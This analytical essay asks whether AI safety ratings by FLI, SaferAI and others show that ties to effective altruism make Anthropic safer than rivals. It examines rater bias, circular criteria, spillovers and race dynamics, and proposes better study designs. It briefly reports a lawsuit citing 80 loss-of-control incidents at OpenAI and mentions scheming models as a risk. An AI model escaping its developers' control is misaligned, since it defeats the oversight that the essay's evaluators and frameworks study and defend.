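Suppose each rating combines a company's true safety, an error that all the raters share, and an error of the rater's own. Two ratings can then correlate because of true safety or the shared error, and the correlation alone can't show which is responsible. If the three parts are independent and vary equally from company to company, the ratings will correlate at 0.67. Averaging a very large number of them would cancel the raters' own errors but not the shared one, so the average would correlate with true safety at only 0.71. If there were no shared error, ratings that correlated at 0.67 would average out to an almost perfect measure of true safety.

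A rough way to see how much the borrowing mattered is to remove the two domains that contain it. Averaging the letter grades in FLI's other four domains for Summer 2025 gives these results:

| Company | All six domains | Without frameworks and existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.57 | 3.10 |
| OpenAI | 1.95 | 2.43 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| xAI | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Meta | 0.88 | 1.00 |

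The order stays the same, so the rank correlation with SaferAI is still 0.70. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grows slightly, from 0.62 to 0.68. FLI would have ranked Anthropic first without using SaferAI or AI Lab Watch, so the agreement is more convincing than it would seem from the list of shared inputs.

But all three raters rely on the companies' own publications, and this test can't remove that shared source. Disclosure bias could affect the scores in FLI's remaining four domains as well as those from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

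### Who funds and staffs the raters

FLI has the most direct tie to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn co-founded FLI in 2014 and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also funds other AI safety work through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names him as the funder who decides whether to complete the grants the fund recommends. Tallinn therefore has a financial interest in the company that always ranks first in the best-known rating, which he helped to create.

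FLI has had ties to Anthropic's competitors too. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave FLI $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, but xAI got an F in 2026. FLI also appears to have had a much larger donor than Tallinn or Musk. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, an unofficial reference page, lists a $665 million gift, which matches the cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. If the figure is about right, FLI has had little need to please Tallinn, Musk or the main EA funders.

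FLI says in its 2025 and 2026 reports that it chose its reviewers partly for their "absence of conflicts of interest". That assurance covers the panel but not FLI's founders, donors or staff, who choose the indicators and collect the evidence. The reviewers' published biographies do not list their research funders or investments, so readers have to take FLI's word for it.

Some reviewers hold other relevant positions. Robert Trager, who joined the panel in 2026, also leads work on international governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder of AI safety, recommended a $2.5 million grant to GovAI for general support. Open Philanthropy's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, once held a stake in Anthropic. The connection to Trager's grades is remote, since a grant to an institute is weak evidence of how one staff member judges a company.

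Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, may find it hard to be completely impartial when grading OpenAI's governance. Her group, Encode, filed a brief in December 2024 supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI subpoenaed the group the following year. But Revanur is one of seven reviewers, and a single reviewer could not produce Anthropic's lead without giving extreme grades in many domains.

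SaferAI has received money through Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers allocate donors' money, often to AI safety projects. One grantmaker gave it most of a remaining budget of about $125,000. The grantmaker wrote "None" under conflicts of interest and described meeting SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, about twice a year. That statement covers only the grantmaker's relationship with SaferAI, not SaferAI's relationship with Anthropic or any other company it rates.

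SaferAI has disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which is a relationship of that second kind. It is unclear who SaferAI's other donors are, how close its founder and staff are to EA, and whether any of them have a financial interest in a rated company. These gaps make it impossible to say confidently that SaferAI has no conflict of interest, but they are not evidence that it has one.

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch without funding, so no donor could have influenced its scores. Its ties were social and intellectual. He announced it on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, helped to design the AI Lab Watch site.

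Ties like these are almost unavoidable in such a small field. Longterm Wiki estimates that Open Philanthropy supplies 55 to 60% of outside funding for AI safety. The estimate is rough, but if it is even close, most nonprofits able to rate AI companies will have some tie to EA. A tie alone is therefore weak evidence that a particular rater is biased.

### The charge of favouritism

Critics can make two charges based on these facts. The simpler one is that the raters favour Anthropic, scoring it higher than its conduct deserves because they like the company, know people there or stand to gain from its success.

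Anthropic's low scores don't rule out favouritism, because a rater could be strict with every company and still be a little less strict with a favourite. Favouritism would change the gap between Anthropic's scores and its rivals'.

Criticism aimed specifically at Anthropic is better evidence of the raters' independence. In 2026 FLI's first recommendation to the company was to restore the commitment to pausing that version 3.0 of its RSP had weakened. Raters who wanted to protect Anthropic would have been unlikely to draw attention to that change, or to its military work, its weakened security standard and the doubts about its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

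FLI also disagrees with Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to lead on safety. It organised an open letter in March 2023 to ask companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months, and a statement in October 2025 to call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, FLI complained that neither had committed to going first.

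SaferAI's scores are another reason to doubt favouritism. Anthropic led OpenAI by only one or two points, though small changes to a few of the 65 criteria would have made the lead much larger. SaferAI also published its reasoning, so readers could easily spot any deliberate generosity.

None of this rules out the rater effect, which can occur without any intention to favour a company. A reviewer can criticise Anthropic severely on military work and still give it the benefit of the doubt on whistleblowing. FLI could largely settle the question by publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously, or by asking some reviewers to grade evidence with the companies' names removed. The second option would be difficult because experts would recognise many of the documents.

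### The charge of circularity

The other criticism is that the raters' criteria and Anthropic's policies come from the same community, so companies score higher for adopting that community's ideas, whether or not those ideas reduce risk. This could be true even if the raters had no bias towards Anthropic.

Safety frameworks show how this could happen. METR, which proposed them, began as a project at a research group founded by Paul Christiano, the former housemate of Dario Amodei and Karnofsky. Anthropic published the first one, SaferAI built a rating around them, and FLI made them one of its six domains. If frameworks turned out to have no effect on what companies do, Anthropic would still have earned a high score for having a detailed one, and FLI and SaferAI would still have agreed that it deserved the score.

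Agreement among the raters doesn't rebut this charge, because they would agree if it were true. Honest, careful raters with no stake in Anthropic's success would also agree if they had all learned what safety looks like from the same people.

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators in FLI's index are even more plainly circular because they concern a company's response to FLI itself. One is whether the company answered FLI's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could reasonably disagree with that statement and still handle its models safely.

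If circularity explained Anthropic's first place, though, its lead should be largest on the ideas most specific to its community, and it isn't. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch each put at least one rival ahead of Anthropic on the danger of rogue AI, and FLI's panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade on existential safety in each of the last two editions of its index. In the Summer 2025 edition, Anthropic did lead OpenAI on existential safety, with a D against an F, but its largest advantage was in governance. University researchers who asked much broader questions also put Anthropic first or second among the big developers in most of their ratings.

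The best reply to the charge is that many of the criteria are older than effective altruism. Stelling and colleagues drew on methods that nuclear power, aviation and finance had developed long before. One criterion is whether a company has an executive in charge of risk, and another covers internal audits. A bank regulator with no interest in rogue AI would probably ask about both. Anthropic scored 75% on the first, three other companies scored 25%, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

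People outside the community have also accepted similar criteria in the European Union's Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts wrote after consulting more than 1,000 interested parties. The experts were not completely separate from the community, since one of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had served on FLI's first panel. But such a large consultation gave companies and other critics a chance to object to ideas that only a small circle believed in.

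This reply works well for criteria such as audits and risk officers, but less well for the choice of which dangers to manage. An AI company can learn from older industries how to set a limit on risk, but not whether a scheming model deserves more attention than a chatbot that encourages self-harm. AI safety researchers made that choice and also set the weight of each criterion.

AI companies are also adopting the practices of mature risk management without most of the data that shaped them. Airlines and nuclear operators improved their methods over decades by investigating accidents and finding out which precautions had failed. SaferAI's paper points out that AI companies may not get that chance, because some failures could be too large to learn from. No company in SaferAI's study published estimates of how likely or how severe the risks it modelled were, and none scored as much as 25% for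 defining how much risk it would accept.

A practice does not protect a company merely because another industry uses it. Banks, for example, had risk committees before the 2008 financial crisis. SaferAI calculates that companies could greatly improve safety by adopting one another's best commitments, but it prefaces the claim with "Assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". The nuclear and aviation precedents make that assumption more plausible for AI, but nobody has tested it by comparing companies' framework scores with how often their safeguards fail.

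## Whether ratings can isolate the effect of EA involvement

Even if raters are right that Anthropic is somewhat safer than OpenAI, that doesn't show that effective altruism (EA) is the reason, because Anthropic might have been just as safe with founders who had no ties to EA. Crediting EA requires an estimate of what would have happened without its involvement, which ratings don't provide because they cover only what happened.

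### One gap, several explanations

Compare an EA-linked developer with a rival. The linked company's score has three parts: what it would have earned without its EA ties, the effect of those ties, and the rater's error. The rival's score is what it would have earned if left alone, plus any change the linked company caused, plus the rater's error. Subtracting the rival's score from the linked company's gives:

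G = E + D + B − S

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | The gap between the two published scores |
| E | The effect of EA ties on the linked company's own score |
| D | Differences that would have existed anyway, for instance because one company has more money |
| B | Rating bias in the linked company's favour |
| S | Spillover: the rise in the rival's score that the linked company caused, or a negative number if it caused a fall |

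If the scores are accurate, B is zero, but three unknowns remain and only one number is known. The figures below are invented. Every row gives a gap of 0.40 points on FLI's grading scale, which is close to Anthropic's actual lead over OpenAI.

| Invented case | E | D | B | S | Gap | E + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA ties help a lot, and the rival copies the results | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
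| EA ties barely matter | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| EA ties hurt a company that would have done well anyway | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| EA ties change nothing inside the company, which drags its rival down | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The last column, the sum of the effects on the two companies, ranges from 0.90 to −0.20 while the gap stays the same. A company shrinks its lead if it persuades its rivals to be careful and widens it if it makes them careless, so the size of the lead is a poor measure of success. The spillover also counts as an effect of EA only if the linked company owes its influence to EA.

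EA could also have an effect without changing the gap in ratings between developers. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of scaling policies. If outsiders with EA ties persuade several companies to adopt the same practice, those companies' scores all rise and the differences between them stay the same.

The phrase "without EA" is ambiguous too. It could mean the same founders with ordinary investors, which Tallinn thinks is the most likely alternative, since well-known AI researchers have no trouble raising money. Or it could mean that nobody founded Anthropic, so there would be no linked company to score, and the people who left OpenAI in 2020 stayed there. Part of today's gap between the two companies' scores may exist because careful researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which would raise Anthropic's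 score and lower OpenAI's without making the industry any more careful.

### Comparing companies

Companies with stronger EA ties tend to score higher, but nearly all the variation in ties comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other six companies in FLI's 2026 index have little or no known connection to EA, yet their scores range from 0.33 to 1.32. Meta scored 0.67 points higher than xAI, though both are American and have very weak ties. That gap is larger than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38) and about the same as its lead over Google DeepMind (0.65). Differences in money, management and willingness to answer FLI's survey can evidently produce gaps as large as those people might attribute to EA.

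Ties to effective altruism vary along with several other things, including capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of general ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A company at the frontier has a wider range of dangerous abilities to test for, more money to spend on testing, and more attention from regulators and the press. These would tend to raise its score whatever its founders believed.

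Adjusting for capability would not fully solve the problem, because Anthropic's leaders say they build frontier models partly for safety. If EA ties helped the company reach the frontier, its capability is one of the effects of those ties. Comparing Anthropic only with equally capable rivals would then leave out that effect, including any harm it caused.

Companies that keep their model weights private also have an advantage. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests. Anthropic keeps its weights private, as do OpenAI and Google for their strongest models. They might do this for safety, but a company that sells access to its models also has a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

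A company's location also affects its ratings. None of the Chinese companies has a known EA tie, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that norms such as self-governance are less prominent in China. Comparing these companies with Anthropic therefore partly measures a difference in business culture. The type of customer a company serves could also affect its ratings. Anthropic sells heavily to businesses, and the three most open companies in Stanford's 2025 transparency index also sold mainly to businesses.

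With nine companies, nobody can separate the influence of EA ties from that of capability, closed weights, location and customers. A statistical model that included all five factors would have only three degrees of freedom left for estimating error. Adding more companies would help only if some broke the pattern. The most useful additions would be a company with strong EA ties and weak models, or a frontier company with no EA ties and an excellent safety record.

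xAI is informative because its founder's views and its rating point in opposite directions. Musk warned about the dangers of AI years before he founded the company. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Musk replied "Dario is right", as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* recounts. Yet xAI got an F two months earlier, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

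Concern about AI is therefore not enough to earn a good rating. xAI's score also nearly halved between December 2025 and July 2026, though Musk's concern probably did not fall by nearly as much. But this is weak evidence against an EA effect, because Musk is not an effective altruist in any documented sense, and EA is claimed to have given Anthropic people and habits as well as concern about AI. xAI does show that a founder's stated fears are a poor substitute for evidence about a company's people or habits.

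### OpenAI before and after the departures

Following OpenAI over time removes some of these problems, because it was American and kept its strongest models closed throughout, while its EA ties changed sharply. The last directors with EA backgrounds left after November 2023, and several prominent safety researchers left in 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned that May and joined Anthropic.

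If those people had kept OpenAI careful, its scores should have fallen after they left. Most ratings began too late to show whether they did. SaferAI published its first scores in October 2024 and FLI in December 2024. OpenAI scored 74% in the Cambridge review of October 2023, but nobody has scored it against the same 42 practices since.

Stanford's transparency index is the best available test, because it had one edition shortly before the board crisis and another six months after it, with largely the same questions. Comparing OpenAI's change with the changes at Google and Meta gives a rough estimate of what was specific to OpenAI:

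| | October 2023 | May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | +6 |

OpenAI's score rose by 5.5 points less than the other two companies' scores did on average. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have improved as much as the other two. Two companies are too few to support that assumption. The 5.5-point gap, on a 100-point scale, is also smaller than the average gain companies made in 2025 by responding to their draft scores. The index also covers matters such as energy use, where an EA-minded director would have had little reason to push for disclosure.

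OpenAI's FLI scores have risen since the first edition, but that edition came out more than a year after the directors left, so the rise could be a partial recovery from an earlier fall. There is some evidence of such a recovery. In July 2025 the panel gave OpenAI an F for existential safety, and the Future of Life Institute advised it to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The grade rose to a D that December and to a D+ in July 2026. There is no grade from 2023, so the ratings can't show whether OpenAI is now below, at or above its earlier standard.

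Delays can also distort comparisons of ratings over time. OpenAI had not yet published its safety framework when Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues did their review in October 2023. It published the framework on 18 December, a month after the boardroom fight. If the departing directors had pushed for the framework, a rater would still have credited OpenAI with it just after they lost their seats, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have made their departure look helpful.

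People can also leave because a company has changed. When Leike resigned, he said OpenAI had been putting products ahead of safety. If he was right, OpenAI had already changed, and his resignation was a result of that change as well as a possible cause of later ones.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safety at Anthropic as well as OpenAI had publicly quit within about a week of each other in February 2026. Over the following months, Anthropic's FLI score fell by 0.01 and OpenAI's by 0.03 compared with the previous edition. Either the departures made little difference to the companies' conduct, or an overall score is too coarse to show the difference.

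### Anthropic as it grew

Anthropic can also be compared with itself over time, because its founders have stayed the same while its value has grown from $623 million in 2021 to about a trillion dollars at its listing. If commercial pressure makes an EA-linked company less cautious, Anthropic's scores should have fallen.

Anthropic's ratings mostly haven't fallen over time. Its FLI score rose between the first two editions and has hardly moved since. Its transparency score was ten points higher in 2025 than in 2023, even though the test was harder. Its SaferAI score fell after 2024, but SaferAI had changed its method. Anthropic also weakened its ASL-3 security standard and dropped its promise to pause. Both are the kind of change that the theory of commercial pressure predicts, but they barely affected the overall scores because gains elsewhere offset them.

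Even a clear fall in Anthropic's score would have been weak evidence about the effect of its EA ties, because those ties did not weaken steadily as its business grew. Karnofsky joined in January 2025, began pushing for a new RSP the next month and led the work that removed the pause commitment. He says he made the change mainly to fix design flaws, such as the pressure on staff to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. An outsider could see this as an EA figure improving a policy or as a growing company dropping a promise that would be expensive to keep, and a lower score would be consistent with either.

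Insiders and observers disagree about whether EA staff change anything. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3* argued that "stacking an org full of EAs seems to make very little difference" to its decisions. Karnofsky argues the opposite. He believes that without something very like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) related to chemical and biological weapons.

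Karnofsky says the RSP had this effect because it made strong protection a public goal. Researchers therefore prioritized classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Other departments then had to build the classifiers into the product, keep them cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemption requests, and get the companies that resell Claude to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks that without a shared goal only some would have cared and the protection would have been weak. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

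This is better evidence of a causal effect than any of the scores, because it identifies a decision and the steps that followed. But Karnofsky is judging a policy he helped invent, at a company where his wife is president. His claim is also about having a framework, which OpenAI has too. In FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up as well as Claude's. OpenAI either reached that standard without strong EA ties or did so partly because Anthropic had gone first, as Amodei's argument about rivals predicts.

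### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

In the strongest version of the race-to-the-top argument, Anthropic's influence on others matters more than its own safety. One careful company can protect the public only from its own models. But if it shows that a precaution is practical, rivals lose their excuse for not taking it, customers and employees start to expect it, and governments can require it without seeming unreasonable.

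Anthropic (2026) says it published its first RSP partly for this reason, and counts the result as a success. By its account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", some companies built similar classifiers against biological weapons, and the principles later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The dates are consistent with this, although "a few months" is generous in Google's case.

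| Date | Event | Time after Anthropic's RSP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | METR develops the idea of scaling policies, with Karnofsky's help | |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes version 1.0 of its RSP | |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request; OpenAI and Google DeepMind say their frameworks are on the way | 38 days |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework | 3 months |
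| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 8 months |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at the Seoul summit | 8 months |

The exact date of the RSP comes from the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Coming first is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies had at least two other reasons to act. METR was promoting the idea, and the British government had asked for policies ahead of its summit. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul meeting, which suggests it was meeting a deadline as much as following an example.

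The contents of the frameworks fit a common source at least as well as they fit direct copying from Anthropic. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, eleven deal with protecting model weights and eight include conditions for halting development. These shared features come from the general idea that METR was promoting. If rivals had copied Anthropic directly, their frameworks should also share features that were Anthropic's own, but its distinctive AI Safety Levels did not spread in the same way. OpenAI calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels".

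Still, a proposal from a small nonprofit probably became easier to accept once a leading company had adopted it. The British government's list of practices had a section on "responsible capability scaling", close to the name Anthropic had given its policy five weeks earlier. Anthropic may therefore have influenced its rivals through governments, though the size of any such spillover is unknown.

If rivals are catching up with Anthropic, the gaps in FLI's scores should also shrink. Subtracting each rival's score from Anthropic's gives a mixed result:

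| Anthropic's lead over | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.48 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| xAI | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 2.01 |

Only OpenAI has come much closer to Anthropic. The average score of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind was 0.97 points above that of Meta and xAI in the first edition and 1.33 points above it in the latest. FLI also noticed the divergence, and Cumming wrote in the headline of the December 2025 announcement that top performers were widening the gap. Perhaps Anthropic's example influences only companies that compete for the same researchers and business customers, or perhaps the richest laboratories had the money to improve and would have done so anyway.

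Even a shrinking gap between the leader and other developers would not be enough to show a race to the top, because the gap also shrinks when the leader's score falls. Scores would have to rise too, and Anthropic's score has been flat since July 2025.

### A pledge and a partial match

The clearest case of a rival publicly following Anthropic came in 2026. On 12 September Amodei called for outside evaluators to have access similar to an employee's and promised that Anthropic would admit them. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same".

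Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the four organisations as credible partners doing valuable work, but judged that the agreements fell short of employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, which it had signed after Altman's promise, without mentioning the promise.

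OpenAI had other reasons to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* puts the decision in the context of the Hugging Face breach and a lawsuit by California, whose attorney general described 80 loss-of-control incidents. OpenAI had also started before Amodei's essay. METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher working inside the company from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code but could publish only a summary, which OpenAI was allowed to redact.

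Anthropic's pledge therefore seems to have prompted OpenAI's promise, while the breach, the accord and the lawsuit may explain much of what OpenAI did afterwards. This fits well with Karnofsky's latest view of how companies influence one another. He used to expect them to compete over the text of their policies, but now expects a few to do good things because some of their staff really believe in them, and the others then to compete to match "the visible aspects".

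The ratings are based largely on what outsiders can see. A rater with one yes-or-no item for embedded evaluators would give both companies the point, even if one company's evaluators had much less access. The scores would then show complete convergence on that item and overstate spillovers.

Other companies can also influence Anthropic. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index that had published its whistleblowing policy, and it had done so only after reporters revealed that the policy contained highly restrictive clauses against criticising the company. The institute told Anthropic to publish its policy too, and Anthropic had done so by the 2026 edition. Bad publicity and the institute's advice probably raised standards at both companies, and EA ties at the leading company did not contribute.

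### Whether retreat spreads too

Rivals could copy a weaker policy as easily as a stronger one. Axios reported that the FLI panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that admitting to constraints is better than retaining promises nobody will follow. But it warns that other companies could use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new safeguards, such as regular public reports on risk.

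RSP 3.0 cannot have started the retreat, though, because the clauses about competitors' conduct in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks were already in force in December 2025, two months before it came out. METR's original 2023 proposal had also suggested that a company might carry on despite unacceptable risk if its rivals were racing ahead, provided it said so openly and had exhausted other ways to stop them. As with the frameworks themselves, a common source could explain why the companies' policies look alike.

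RSP 3.0 could still cause later retreats, because critics can no longer point to Anthropic as a company that has promised to stop regardless of what others do. Karnofsky expects little harm from this because he doesn't believe any frontier company would have paused for long on its own. If he is right, the old promises raised companies' scores without making a pause more likely.

### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

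The objection about acceleration concerns a harm that comparing developers' conduct would not reveal. Its strongest version starts at OpenAI, where Amodei and several of his co-founders led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published the research showing that language models improve predictably with size. They then founded another company to do the same work, and its safety reputation attracted researchers who might otherwise have avoided the field. On this argument, each strong Claude model gives rivals a reason to release their own sooner, which leaves society less time to prepare, and careful testing at Anthropic cannot restore that time.

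*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that people use the phrase "race dynamics" for several mechanisms. One is that better models from one company push others to pursue capability at the expense of safety. A new competitor could also attract investors to the whole industry, or teach rivals which techniques work. These effects need separate tests because a rival that hurries a release might cut its safety testing short, while one that merely raises more money might test more.

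Recent events are consistent with a race but do not show who is driving it. Amodei wrote in his essay that companies must improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. International Business Times pointed out that OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface the same day as the Haiku release. A critic can fairly say Anthropic did not slow down. But Google, OpenAI, Meta and several Chinese companies were also competing hard, and would have been without Anthropic.

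The disagreement depends largely on what would have taken Anthropic's place. In the invented example below, an ordinary frontier company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a company linked to effective altruism has a 0.8% chance. The totals add up these small risks.

| Invented case | Linked or replacement company | Four rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody founds the company | – | 4 × 1.0% | 4.0% |
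| An ordinary company takes its place | 1.0% | 4 × 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Linked company, and rivals become more careful | 0.8% | 4 × 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Linked company, and rivals hurry | 0.8% | 4 × 1.1% | 5.2% |

In the last two rows, the linked company behaves identically and would earn the same safety score, but it reduces overall risk in one case and increases it in the other. If nobody would have replaced it, it has to cut each rival's risk by 0.2 percentage points to offset its own. It does some good even without influencing its rivals if an ordinary company would have taken its place.

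Tallinn thinks the founders would have found other investors, which would weaken the charge that his money sped things up. That argument doesn't apply to the founders, who could have chosen not to start the company. Nobody has good evidence on whether another team of similar quality would have appeared.

The ratings largely leave out how much a company speeds up its rivals. None of FLI's 37 indicators measures this, although reviewers criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for racing towards AI that improves itself. AI Lab Watch gave some credit for keeping capabilities research private, within a category worth 8% of the total. A rater could add an indicator for this, but would face the same problem of deciding how fast the rivals would have gone anyway.

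### Designs that would do better

The missing baseline for OpenAI is probably the easiest gap to fill. Researchers could collect archived policies, papers and release announcements from 2017 onwards and score each year using the same criteria. Safety frameworks did not exist before 2023, so the criteria would have to cover conduct, such as whether a company delayed a release or brought in outside testers. For example, in 2019, while Karnofsky sat on its board, OpenAI took about nine months to release the full GPT-2 model because of concerns about misuse. Scorers should see the documents with names and dates removed where possible. The results would still reflect only what OpenAI published, but would cover the years before Anthropic existed and the period when OpenAI's own EA ties were strongest.

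With such a series, researchers could study changes of staff and directors properly. The basic calculation is the one applied to the transparency index above:

effect = (linked company after − before) − (comparison companies after − before)

Comparing a developer's scores before and after people linked to effective altruism join or leave would be more convincing if it covered many arrivals and departures, and if researchers recorded beforehand which practices they expected to change. The best events to study are those whose timing is unrelated to safety, such as the end of a director's fixed term. A resignation in protest is a poor test because the dispute behind it could have changed the scores by itself.

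Records of internal decisions would give the most direct evidence. Researchers could randomly sample decisions that set safety against cost or speed, and record the options, who argued for each and what the company did. Coders who did not know which employees had EA ties could then judge whether an argument changed the outcome. Karnofsky says that when Anthropic's staff consider loosening the classifiers or exempting a customer from them, people often object that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. Exemption decisions are a promising source because they are frequent, similar to one another and likely to leave written records. The researchers would also need to study the same kind of decision at OpenAI, since employees with no connection to EA might raise the same objections there.

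The main obstacle is access to information inside the companies. The lawsuit in California may make some of OpenAI's records public, but those records would not be a fair sample, because lawyers choose documents to win a case. Embedded evaluators could see much more. Anthropic says they should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it. A study of EA's influence would need evaluators who were also independent of EA. METR is an awkward choice because it developed the idea of scaling policies with Karnofsky. He acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company.

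Forecasts could substitute for the missing counterfactual in measuring spillovers. Before Anthropic announces a new safety practice, a panel of forecasters unaware of the coming announcement could estimate how likely each rival is to adopt the practice within a year. If rivals repeatedly adopted Anthropic's practices more often than forecast, but did not exceed the forecasts for practices Anthropic had not adopted, that would be fairly strong evidence of influence. The same panel could forecast rivals' release dates before each new Claude model, to test whether Claude releases lead rivals to release their own models sooner.
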